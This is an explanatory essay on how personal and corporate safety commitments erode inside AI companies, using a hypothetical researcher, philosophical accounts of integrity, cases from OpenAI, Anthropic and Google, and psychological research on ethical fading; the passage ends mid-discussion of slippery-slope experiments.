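# Keeping one's principles under pressure inside AI companies

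## What counts as losing one's principles at work?

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a research team on safeguards at the American AI company Anthropic, explained his resignation to his former colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic*. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This difficulty is old and occurs in every kind of workplace. People take a job with some idea of what they will and won't do, and the job then gives them reasons, good and bad, to do otherwise. At AI companies those ideas often concern safety, honesty, or how customers may use the product.

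A frontier AI company, or AI lab, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Examples are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Employees in many industries have moral views about what they make, but AI labs are unusual because many of the people who build the product think it could cause a catastrophe and build it anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said at Davos that AI progress is going too fast and has called for regulation to slow the leading companies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). The usual defence is that somebody will build these systems, so careful people had better be among the builders. Anthropic began in roughly that spirit. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 and pledged to take safety more seriously than their competitors did, according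 to Global News's *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. Sharma's own work included defences against people who might use AI to help them carry out a biological attack, a job nobody can do well without believing that the product could do great harm.

A commitment is something a person or company has resolved or promised to do, or not to do, even when that means giving something up. A researcher who thinks outside testing is a good idea has only an opinion until she resolves to stick to it even if it delays a launch. Institutional pressure is the influence of an organisation's pay, goals, hierarchy, deadlines and social life on what its members say and do. A launch date and a well-liked manager can be enough to create it, without any order from above.

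Conscience is a person's own judgement about whether it is right or wrong for them to take part in an act, whatever their organisation decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Conscience* compares it to an empty box that can hold any moral view. For example, some doctors refuse on grounds of conscience to perform abortions, and others perform them on the same grounds. In an AI company, one engineer may feel bound by conscience not to work on a new model, while a colleague who expects the model to speed up medical research feels bound to finish it sooner.

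Someone whose conscience and employer disagree can object or leave. The economist Albert O. Hirschman called these options voice and exit in a 1970 book, summarised in Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*. Voice means trying to change the organisation by objecting, from inside or in public. Exit means leaving it, quietly or with an explanation. Leaving ends a person's complicity and can also act as a signal that pushes the organisation to change, while objecting is often more stressful. Whistleblowing is a form of voice in which someone discloses wrongdoing or danger in their organisation to someone able to act on it. Definitions differ on whether telling a manager counts. *Internal Reporting*, by Ethical Systems, calls disclosures within the organisation "internal reporting" and disclosures to the press or a government agency "external whistle blowing".

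### Four changes that look alike from outside

In her first year at a frontier AI company, a hypothetical researcher called Ruth argues that the company must not release a model before outside testers have examined it. Three years later, the company proposes to release a model with no outside testing, and Ruth, who now sits on the committee that decides, votes in favour. Anyone who compared the minutes of the two meetings would see that she used to oppose this and now accepts it, but not why. At least four quite different histories could explain the change in her position.

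Ruth may have honestly changed her mind. Suppose that outside testers examined six of the company's models in the intervening years and found nothing the internal team had missed, and that Ruth concluded the outside tests added delay and little safety. The change is honest if she can name what she learned, and if in her first year she would have agreed, before knowing where it led, that this kind of finding ought to count. Ruth meets both conditions. The philosopher Victoria Davion has argued that a person can change radically and keep her integrity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Integrity* lists dogmatism and rigidity among the traits that can defeat it. Ruth would have been dogmatic if she had ignored six results to stay consistent.

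Ruth knew less when she was younger, so it isn't obvious that her earlier opinion should count at all. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the problem with a story about a Russian nobleman who plans to make a fortune and give it away. The nobleman expects to be less idealistic by the time he is rich, so he asks his wife to promise that the money will be given away even if he protests. Christine Korsgaard, another philosopher, objects that he is treating his future self as a stranger. She argues that he should act on a principle he could endorse on reflection both now and later, and then trust himself. On this view, Ruth can overrule her earlier opinion, but only if she keeps the principle behind it, something like "don't release a model without good grounds for thinking it safe", and the new evidence changes what that principle requires.

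In another version of the story, Ruth knowingly compromises. She still thinks outside testing should come first, but she votes for the release because the head of research has agreed in return to let outsiders test the next model, which will be much more capable. The test is whether she can say what she gave up, what she got for it, and what would make her refuse next time. Such a compromise may be wise and still affect her integrity. The composer Dmitri Shostakovich, on one reading, hid anti-Stalinist irony in his music. According to the encyclopedia entry on integrity, he had considerable strength of character, but his many compromises did affect his integrity as an artist.

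A compromise can pass the test for being made knowingly and still be a bad one. If Ruth had traded her vote for a promotion, she could have stated the terms just as clearly. Cheshire Calhoun would call that a failure of integrity, because a person who sells out her views for a reward, or recants them under pressure, doesn't treat her own judgement as one that should matter to other people. Calhoun allows that "a special sort of story" could excuse it. Much of the argument over whether safety-minded people should work at AI companies is about what that story would have to include.

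Erosion is the weakening of a commitment through pressure or habit, without a reason the person would have accepted beforehand. In this version, the first release without outside testing was a minor update with a Friday deadline, and Ruth let it go. The next model was only slightly larger. By the third year nobody raised the matter, and when a new colleague asked about it, Ruth answered that the company's rivals didn't wait for outside testers either. But the rivals weren't waiting in her first year, and she knew that when she argued for waiting. The test is whether she has a reason that arose after she made the commitment and before her conduct changed. If every reason she offers is one she had already weighed and rejected, or one she found after she began voting the other way, the commitment has eroded. Because she may be entirely sincere, erosion is hard to tell from an honest change of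 mind, for Ruth as much as for anyone watching.

In a case of hypocrisy, Ruth never meant to hold out for outside testing. She argued for it because people on the safety team admired that position, and she still recommends it at conferences while voting against it in committee. The test is whether what she tells people who care about the commitment matches what she does where they can't see. A hypocrite knows about the mismatch and hides it, while someone whose commitment has eroded may well be surprised when shown the old minutes.

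Critics often call executives hypocrites for warning about AI while selling it. By this test, doing both is not enough to make someone a hypocrite. Amodei is open about both, and he asks for rules that would presumably bind his own company, so judging by his public record, he is making a knowing compromise. The terms of that compromise may still be bad, and evidence that he says one thing in public and works for another in private would change this judgment.

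Real cases will be more mixed than Ruth's. She could have voted partly because of the six test results and partly because of fatigue, and she may not know how much each mattered. All four tests also depend on what she believed three years ago, which she will mostly have to recall from memory unless she wrote it down.

### Williams on integrity, and the trouble with bad commitments

A person can drop an opinion without losing a principle, and the British philosopher Bernard Williams offered a way to tell which commitments matter. People have many commitments, from mild loyalty to a sports team to the promises of a marriage, and nobody keeps them all, because they clash and change. Williams was interested in the ones that make up a person's life, so that someone who abandoned them would lose her sense of what makes that life her own. Philosophers call these identity-conferring commitments,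 or ground projects, and Williams described such a commitment as "the condition of my existence". On his account, a person has integrity when she acts from these commitments or, in his 1981 wording quoted by Webber (2023), from "those dispositions and motivations that are most deeply" her own.

On this account, whether Ruth's vote shows a loss of integrity depends on what the commitment meant to her. If she joined the company because she thought someone inside had to insist on outside checks, and would otherwise have stayed at her university, then she loses integrity as that commitment erodes. If she merely preferred outside testing to the alternatives, she has changed her mind about policy. Calhoun objects that this view is too narrow, since we also expect people of integrity to show it in matters that are not central to their lives. The objection is persuasive when applied to work, where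 a commitment can weaken through small decisions that nobody would call central to their life.

Williams developed the idea in an attack on utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should always do whatever produces the most well-being. One of his examples was George, a pacifist chemist who could take a job in weapons research. Williams also denied that integrity is a virtue. Kindness motivates a person to help others and courage enables her to act when she is afraid, but integrity neither motivates nor enables action. As Webber explains, Williams thought that a disposition to act on one's deepest commitments simply because they are one's own would look self-indulgent. So when Ruth objects to a release, she should be thinking about the people the model might hurt, rather than mainly about keeping her own record clean.

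The standard objection is that the account places no limit on what the deepest commitments are. Bauman (2011), in *Integrity, Identity, and Why Moral Exemplars Do What Is Right*, observes that a committed Mafia boss may seem to have some form of integrity. A fanatic would have a great deal of it. Philosophers have tried several repairs:

- Lynne McFall thinks that nobody can keep a straight face while praising the integrity of a man who let nothing, truth and justice included, come between him and his money. He has ruled nothing out, so he has no principle to betray. Against this, a ruthless money-maker may well have rules of a sort and face hard choices about them. McFall herself allows that a person who does abhorrent things on principle may have personal integrity while lacking moral integrity.
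- Calhoun treats integrity as a social matter. A person of integrity stands up for her best judgement among others who are also trying to work out what is worth doing, and the fanatic fails because he doesn't properly respect their judgement. How much respect is proper remains unclear, given that the people we most admire for their integrity often held out against nearly everybody.
- John Cottingham, in *Integrity and Fragmentation*, argues that commitment to one's own projects, however authentic, is not enough. The projects must also answer to objective values that we did not create.

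None of these gives two people who disagree about AI a test they could both apply. An executive who overrules every safety delay because his deepest conviction is that faster AI will save lives has integrity in Williams's sense, and so does the researcher who resigns in protest. Williams's account helps us judge whether a person has stayed true to her commitments, but not whether those commitments were good.

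Conscience has the same limitation. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, because his conscience has absorbed the rules of a society that regarded Jim as property. If months of friendship and habit had worn those rules away without any argument, Huck and Jim would both have been better off. Calling a change erosion criticises how a person lost a commitment, but leaves open whether the commitment was worth keeping.

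### Why the person and the company can come apart

Companies also make commitments, in published safety policies, founding charters and their chief executives' public promises. But a company has no conscience, and its commitments weaken differently from a person's. Directors amend a document, or managers stop applying one that is still in force. An outsider can often compare the old text of a policy with the new one, but can't do the same for Ruth's commitments because they have no published text.

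A company's principles can therefore give way while an employee's commitment holds, or the other way round. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the same week as Sharma, objected to the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT and wrote of a possible "erosion of OpenAI's own principles to maximise engagement". By her account, which Global News quotes, she still cared about the questions she had joined to help answer, but the company seemed to have stopped asking them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a last resort in 2024 but now defends it as a way to keep access free. Suppose instead that Ruth's company keeps its rule on outside testing word for word, but her own commitment fades until she is used to scheduling the tests for the last two days before a launch, when no result could change the date.

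Sharma wrote that he had seen the difficulty of keeping to one's principles "within myself" and "within the organization", where he and his colleagues "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is one employee's testimony, and outsiders can't check what he says about the company because his confidentiality agreements forbid him to share the internal documents that contain the details.

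The two kinds of weakening can also hide each other. A researcher may come to define her own commitment as doing whatever the company's safety policy requires. She then still complies fully each time the company loosens the policy, so she has no way of noticing that either the policy or her own commitment has weakened.

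## How do an AI company's promises weaken?

A company can fail to keep a promise without changing its wording, and comparing old and new versions of the text won't reveal this. OpenAI seems to have failed to keep its best-known safety promise in this way.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, would lead the team, which aimed to solve the problem within four years. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI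 Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The promise was looser than it looked. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would spend the compute "over the next four years" on superintelligence alignment. It expected many teams to contribute, so their work could arguably count toward the promise. It also named no yearly amount, so a manager who turned down the Superalignment team's request in the sixth month could have truthfully said that three and a half years remained.

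Ten months after the announcement, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI had never allocated it the promised compute. According to Quartz's summary of the reporting, leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and its budget never came close to 20%. In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of all the compute OpenAI had by 2024, the shortfall is smaller than it appears. But OpenAI's compute would have had to grow at least tenfold in ten months for 1–2% of the new total to equal 20% of the old one.

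OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when Leike and Sutskever resigned, and folded its work into broader research (Goldman, 2024). The four years run until July 2027, so a defender could say that the promise isn't yet due. The company did not immediately respond when Quartz asked about the shortfall. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor fit with much traditional work on AI safety, though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects" (quoted in Tech Brew). His remarks may explain why the team was a low priority, but not why the company named a figure.

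The team could see each refusal. Colleagues elsewhere in the company could read the announcement, but they had little reason to think anything was wrong unless someone on the team told them. Even the team would have found a single refusal hard to interpret, because researchers at an AI lab always compete for chips.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted largely of if-then promises. If a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell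 behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering development and deployment.

The promise to pause stayed in place until February 2026, but Anthropic loosened some of the requirements around it before then. In October 2024 it reviewed its own compliance and disclosed several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) lists in its history of the policy. One set of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit, a delay few companies would have disclosed voluntarily. Anthropic extended the limit to six months so that staff wouldn't rush the tests, and concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". Rushed tests can miss what a model is able to do, but the extension also loosened a requirement the company had failed to meet.

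In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model. The standard had exempted the company from defending against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and a revised footnote extended that exemption to any sophisticated insider. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it activated its ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting the standard.

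On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its scaling policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy and dropped the promise to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also sets itself public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

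Anthropic logs these changes publicly, so any employee could have followed them. The company also has a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy. It helps when a team ignores a rule, but it offers little to someone who thinks the rule itself has become too weak, because following the new version is not a breach.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either.
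- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had moved slowly.
- No company could meet the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to reach, but chose not to because this would have betrayed the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for that, since outsiders would have found it much harder to spot a promise weakened in this way. Version 3.0 also added duties, including risk reports every three to six months and outside review of some of them. One of the non-binding goals was to build an internal method for finding ways around its models' safeguards that would match everything found by the outsiders it pays to look for them.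 Anthropic finished the method in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But every company has that freedom, and the old promise was valuable because it limited Anthropic's discretion over whether to pause.

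### Google's pledge on weapons

Google changed its policy in a single edit. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone programme, the company published AI principles that listed four "Applications we will not pursue". These were weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone to do so (as quoted by Data Center Dynamics); surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"; technologies likely to cause overall harm; and technologies whose purpose conflicted with international law and human rights.

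Even this pledge left room for interpretation. Software that sorts drone footage might not have injury as its "principal purpose", though someone may use the results to choose a target. But the list did rule some things out, and it was still online on 30 January 2025, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025). By 4 February, Google had removed it and instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The criticism is fair in one respect, because an employee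 who could once say that the principles forbade a project can now only ask whether the oversight was appropriate.

*Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that Google, when asked for its reasons, referred reporters to a blog post with the line "We believe democracies should lead in AI development". This is a reason to work with democratic governments, including their armed forces. It doesn't explain why Google also needed to drop its limit on surveillance that violates international norms, since a democracy ought to be able to accept that limit. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish a motive.

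### Does pausing alone just help careless rivals?

Google and Anthropic both cited competition. Anthropic, which set out the argument more fully, said the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

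Anthropic's argument for giving up its promise was already available when it made the promise, which is a warning sign of erosion. It had competitors in 2023, and by its own account it recognised then that the strictest safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that governments would have stepped in by the time it needed them. It has since learned that they haven't, and that dangerous capabilities are harder to measure than it expected. Those are real discoveries, and a reasonable person in 2023 might well have agreed in advance that they should count. But the company gave up the promise because of a forecast, since it also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it pauses and others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

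The argument against pausing also assumes that rivals are less careful. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its own, and counts this as a success of its approach. If those policies constrain the companies, a pause would give the lead to rivals with comparable safeguards, and less would be lost than the argument suggests. If the policies do little to constrain them, which the story of OpenAI's compute gives some reason to suspect, the case against pausing is stronger, but Anthropic's policy has had less influence than the company claims.

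Any lab can say the same about its competitors, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The natural remedy is for each lab to promise to stop if the others do. Version 3.0 includes commitments of this kind, but they apply only where Anthropic "can be confident" that other developers are doing the same, and there is no agreed way to check this yet.

Much depends on how long the pause would last. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and pushed back the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote of "costly delays". The company evidently didn't think a six-week delay would let careless rivals take the lead. But it chose this delay, and Amodei said no particular safety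 problem had forced it. The 2023 promise could have required an open-ended stop while the company worked on safeguards that nobody yet knew how to build.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a stop of that kind, calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Yet he also writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI can't be built safely, "we would stop". If stopping alone only helps careless developers, stopping would be a mistake even then. So Amodei seems to accept that some dangers would justify stopping whatever others did, and the point of the original policy was to say in advance what those dangers were.

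The competitive argument is a good argument against a single company halting indefinitely with careless rivals close behind. It is a much weaker argument against a binding promise to pause for a limited time, or against making any binding promise. Nobody has good evidence about how the rest of the industry would respond to a long pause, because no leading lab has tried one.

### What leaders wrote in private

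Private notes can be closer to what someone thought at the time than public explanations, which come after a decision and have an audience. A lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, made some of these notes public. Musk accused the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of manipulating him into giving $38 million to OpenAI when it was a charity, and of later turning it into a for-profit business. The evidence included Brockman's diary. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the trial "laid bare" some of Silicon Valley's inner workings through emails, text messages and diary entries.

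According to Fortune (2026), the court had to decide whether Altman's and Brockman's messages to Musk had created a formal charitable trust and whether the two men had then violated it. A diary can help answer this because it may show what its author believed he had promised. But it needs careful reading, because people use diaries to try out thoughts they later reject, and in a trial the other side's lawyers choose which passages to quote.

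The trial ended without a ruling on the promise. On 18 May 2026, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Semafor reported that OpenAI's lawyers had called the case "sour grapes" and said Musk sued only once ChatGPT had succeeded. That may be true of Musk, but it doesn't show how Brockman understood his obligations when he was writing.

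Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar. In July 2025, its CEO, Dario Amodei, told employees in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* published the message, in which he admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. The American Bazaar also quotes him as writing "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are".

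Anthropic's willingness to take investment from authoritarian governments looks more like a knowing compromise than an erosion of principle. Amodei said what he was giving up and that he hoped to gain enough capital to stay competitive. But he also made the abandoned principle sound less reasonable than it was. He wrote that it is hard to run a company on the rule that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success". No business could follow that rule, but Anthropic had only been refusing investment from authoritarian governments, which is a much narrower rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* pointed out that the narrower rule also fitted Amodei's earlier view that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world".

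According to Fortune (2026), Amodei apologised in March 2026 for the tone of a different leaked memo, in which he attacked OpenAI over its dealings with the Pentagon. In his November essay, he defended Anthropic's compromises in general terms. He granted that the company had "made many mistakes" in trying to stay at the front without speeding up the race, but said that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't.

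### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best example of the company accepting a loss. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. That September, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

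NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand for unrestricted access. He accepted that the armed forces should make their own operational decisions, and said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's AI systems aren't reliable enough for them, which leaves open whether he would object if the systems were more reliable.

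On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Within days Hegseth formally designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

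Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply chain risk under two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under one of them. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" in criticising the government, Fortune (2026) reported. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company had noble intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court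 would probably agree to rehear the case.

Anthropic says the ban has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The company has an interest in making the harm look large, but the contract alone was worth $200 million, and losing the contractors' business must also have hurt. It could evidently survive the loss, as investors valued it at $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November. Anthropic had refused two uses of Claude, but not its use in war generally. The armed forces still used it in the January raid on Venezuela and in the war with Iran, TechSpot reports.

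### What the promises that held have in common

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its dispute with the Pentagon peaked three days later. The company had the same leaders and competitors throughout, so the leaders' character can't fully explain why it dropped that promise but kept its commitment in the Pentagon dispute.

A likelier explanation is that the Pentagon demanded an answer. To give way, Amodei would have had to agree to particular uses that he had said were wrong, with his staff and the press watching. Anthropic never faced a choice like that over its promise to pause. That promise would have applied at some unknown date, at a level of danger that Anthropic had largely left undefined and would have had to measure with inconclusive tests. OpenAI's leaders could let their promise lapse without ever deciding to break it, because they only had to keep refusing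 requests for chips.

Another part of Anthropic's policy supports this explanation. The company described the ASL-3 safeguards in detail before it needed them, and when it did need them, it put them in place at what it calls "reasonable costs". But it narrowed the security standard that same month, so it kept even this promise only in part. It had never spelled out most of the safeguards that it later decided it couldn't promise.

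A narrow promise may also be easier to keep. By the time of the confrontation, Anthropic had given up all but two of its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, and those two left it free to do nearly everything else the department wanted. A pause, by contrast, would have stopped work on its main product. One could also describe the Pentagon negotiations as gradually reducing a longer list of limits to two.

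Google's case is hard to reconcile with this argument. Its pledge on weapons was about as clear as Anthropic's two limits, but Google removed it anyway, and anyone could see that it was gone. A clear promise makes a retreat easier to notice, and Google apparently accepted that. Google could also choose when to act, whereas Anthropic had to respond to someone else's demand.

This handful of promises comes from only three companies, and they are well known mostly because something went wrong with them. Journalists seldom report that a company kept its word, so these examples may leave out many kept promises and make failure look more common than it is. It is also too early to say whether Anthropic's refusal will last. By late November 2026 it had held for nine months, while Google kept its weapons pledge for more than six years before dropping it.

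## Why is gradual change hard to notice in oneself?

Ruth, the hypothetical researcher who now votes for releases without outside testing, may have given up her commitment without ever deciding to. She only had to answer one small question at a time, such as whether to hold back a minor update. Psychologists have several plausible explanations of how someone can do this without noticing what the answers add up to, but the experiments behind them are weaker than popular accounts suggest, and one of the best known has been discredited.

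### How a moral question drops out of view

*Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) argued that people can act in their own interest while falsely believing that they have kept to their principles. In ethical fading, another feature of a decision, such as its cost or deadline, takes up so much attention that the person stops seeing a moral question in it. She still holds her values but doesn't apply them because nothing in the situation seems to call for them. Robert Prentice of the University of Texas gives the example of an internal auditor whose boss asks for improper changes to the earnings figures in the week when the company is choosing whom to lay off. The auditor is likely to think mainly about keeping the job.

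*Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman, 2019) divides an ethical decision into three phases. Beforehand, people imagine how they will behave and think about the kind of person they want to be. When they have to act, they ask what makes sense at that moment. Afterwards, they remember their conduct as closer to their values than it was.

Suppose Ruth thinks on Monday that she would speak up if anyone proposed to skip outside testing. On Friday her committee discusses whether an update can ship before the weekend. Her colleagues ask whether the internal tests have passed and how long the customer can wait. Ruth answers both questions honestly, and nobody mentions outside testing. A month later she remembers that the committee looked at safety and saw no problem, which is nearly true. She thought about her principles on Monday and again a month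 later, but she had nothing to decide either time.

Tenbrunsel and Messick named four things that make this kind of self-deception easier. The first is euphemism. Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading* mentions people who say they just "greased the wheels" when they paid a bribe, and an AI company might call a release without outside testing a "fast-track release". The second is small steps, because each looks much like the one before. The third is mistakes about cause and effect, as when Ruth blames the launch schedule for something she voted for. The fourth is that people see events from their own point of view, and Ruth knows she means well.

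Experiments show that how a choice is described affects what people do. Rees and colleagues report that players were less generous in a game called "Wall Street" than in a "community" game with identical payoffs. *Stumbling into bad behavior*, by Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, describes another experiment, in which participants who faced a modest fine for breaking an agreement cheated more than those who faced no penalty. Bazerman and Tenbrunsel think the fine turned a moral choice into a financial one. A safety policy could have the same effect if staff came to treat breaching it to avoid a delay as a business trade-off.

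Showing that people in such experiments failed to see the moral question is harder. In one study, negotiators who could win $100 misrepresented their information more often than those who could win $1. Other researchers concluded that the negotiators had calculated that lying would earn them more. Rees and colleagues suggest that the larger prize may have kept them from thinking about the moral question, but the result fits both explanations. A study of time pressure supports their view better. Negotiators who stood to lose something lied more than those who stood to gain, but only when they had to hurry. If the lies had been deliberate, the negotiators would presumably have lied just as much with time to think.

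Many cases probably fall somewhere between knowing and not knowing. Rees and colleagues quote a trader who knew, as did others in his business, that the steady returns of Bernard Madoff's investment fund were statistically impossible. "You'd stop yourself from wondering," he said of the time before the fund turned out to be a huge fraud.

Treating a moral question as a technical one isn't always a mistake. When Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days late, it probably just had a scheduling problem. A company that debated the ethics of every missed deadline would get little done, and its staff might stop listening.

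### How people excuse what they do notice

An older theory covers people who see the moral question and talk themselves out of it. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, called this moral disengagement. On his account, people usually hold back from doing wrong because they expect to think badly of themselves afterwards. They can switch off this self-reproach for a particular act without changing their general standards. Bandura described eight ways of doing so, which fall into four groups:

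- They make the act look better. A worthy purpose justifies it ("the revenue pays for our safety research"), a mild name disguises it, or a comparison with someone worse makes it seem harmless ("our rivals don't test at all").
- They shrink their own part in it. The chief executive gave the order, or the whole committee voted.
- They ignore or play down the harm. This is easy when any victims are in the future and nobody can say who they will be.
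- They think less of the people they harm, by treating them as less than fully human or by blaming them. A company might point out that a user who came to harm had ignored the warnings.

Some of these excuses are also good reasons. Ruth's rivals may really skip outside testing, and the revenue may really pay for safety research. Anthropic used both a worthy purpose and a comparison with rivals when it explained why it had dropped its promise to pause, and its argument had some force. Ruth can use Bandura's list to decide which of her own arguments to re-examine, but a match with the list doesn't show that an argument is wrong.

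Excuses for one act may also make the next one easier. In *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, people who behaved unethically and then justified it on moral grounds became more willing to behave unethically again. The effect was stronger among those who cared less about being a moral person, which is mildly encouraging for companies whose safety researchers took the job for moral reasons. But in two of the three studies, people only imagined what they had done and what they would do next.

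### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

The best-known evidence that small ethical lapses lead to larger ones comes from *The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015). It reports four studies that used three different tasks and measured unethical behaviour at several points in time, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope*. People were more likely to cheat when the temptation grew gradually than when a large temptation arrived suddenly. The researchers attributed this to moral disengagement, since a small misdeed is easier to justify than a big one.

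In 2017, Nils Köbis and colleagues at VU Amsterdam found instead that people were much more likely to pay for a large bribe when they could do so at once than when they could start with a smaller one. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes the first study, in which 86 students played an auction game and could bribe a public official for an unfair advantage. One group could take the official on holiday straight away, which gave them the advantage in every later round. The other group could first invite him to a banquet, which gave them the advantage in a quarter of the later rounds, and then add the holiday. According to Jewish Business News, both routes cost the same overall. Three further experiments gave similar results, and neither the size of the payoffs nor the players' opinions of the bribes could explain them.

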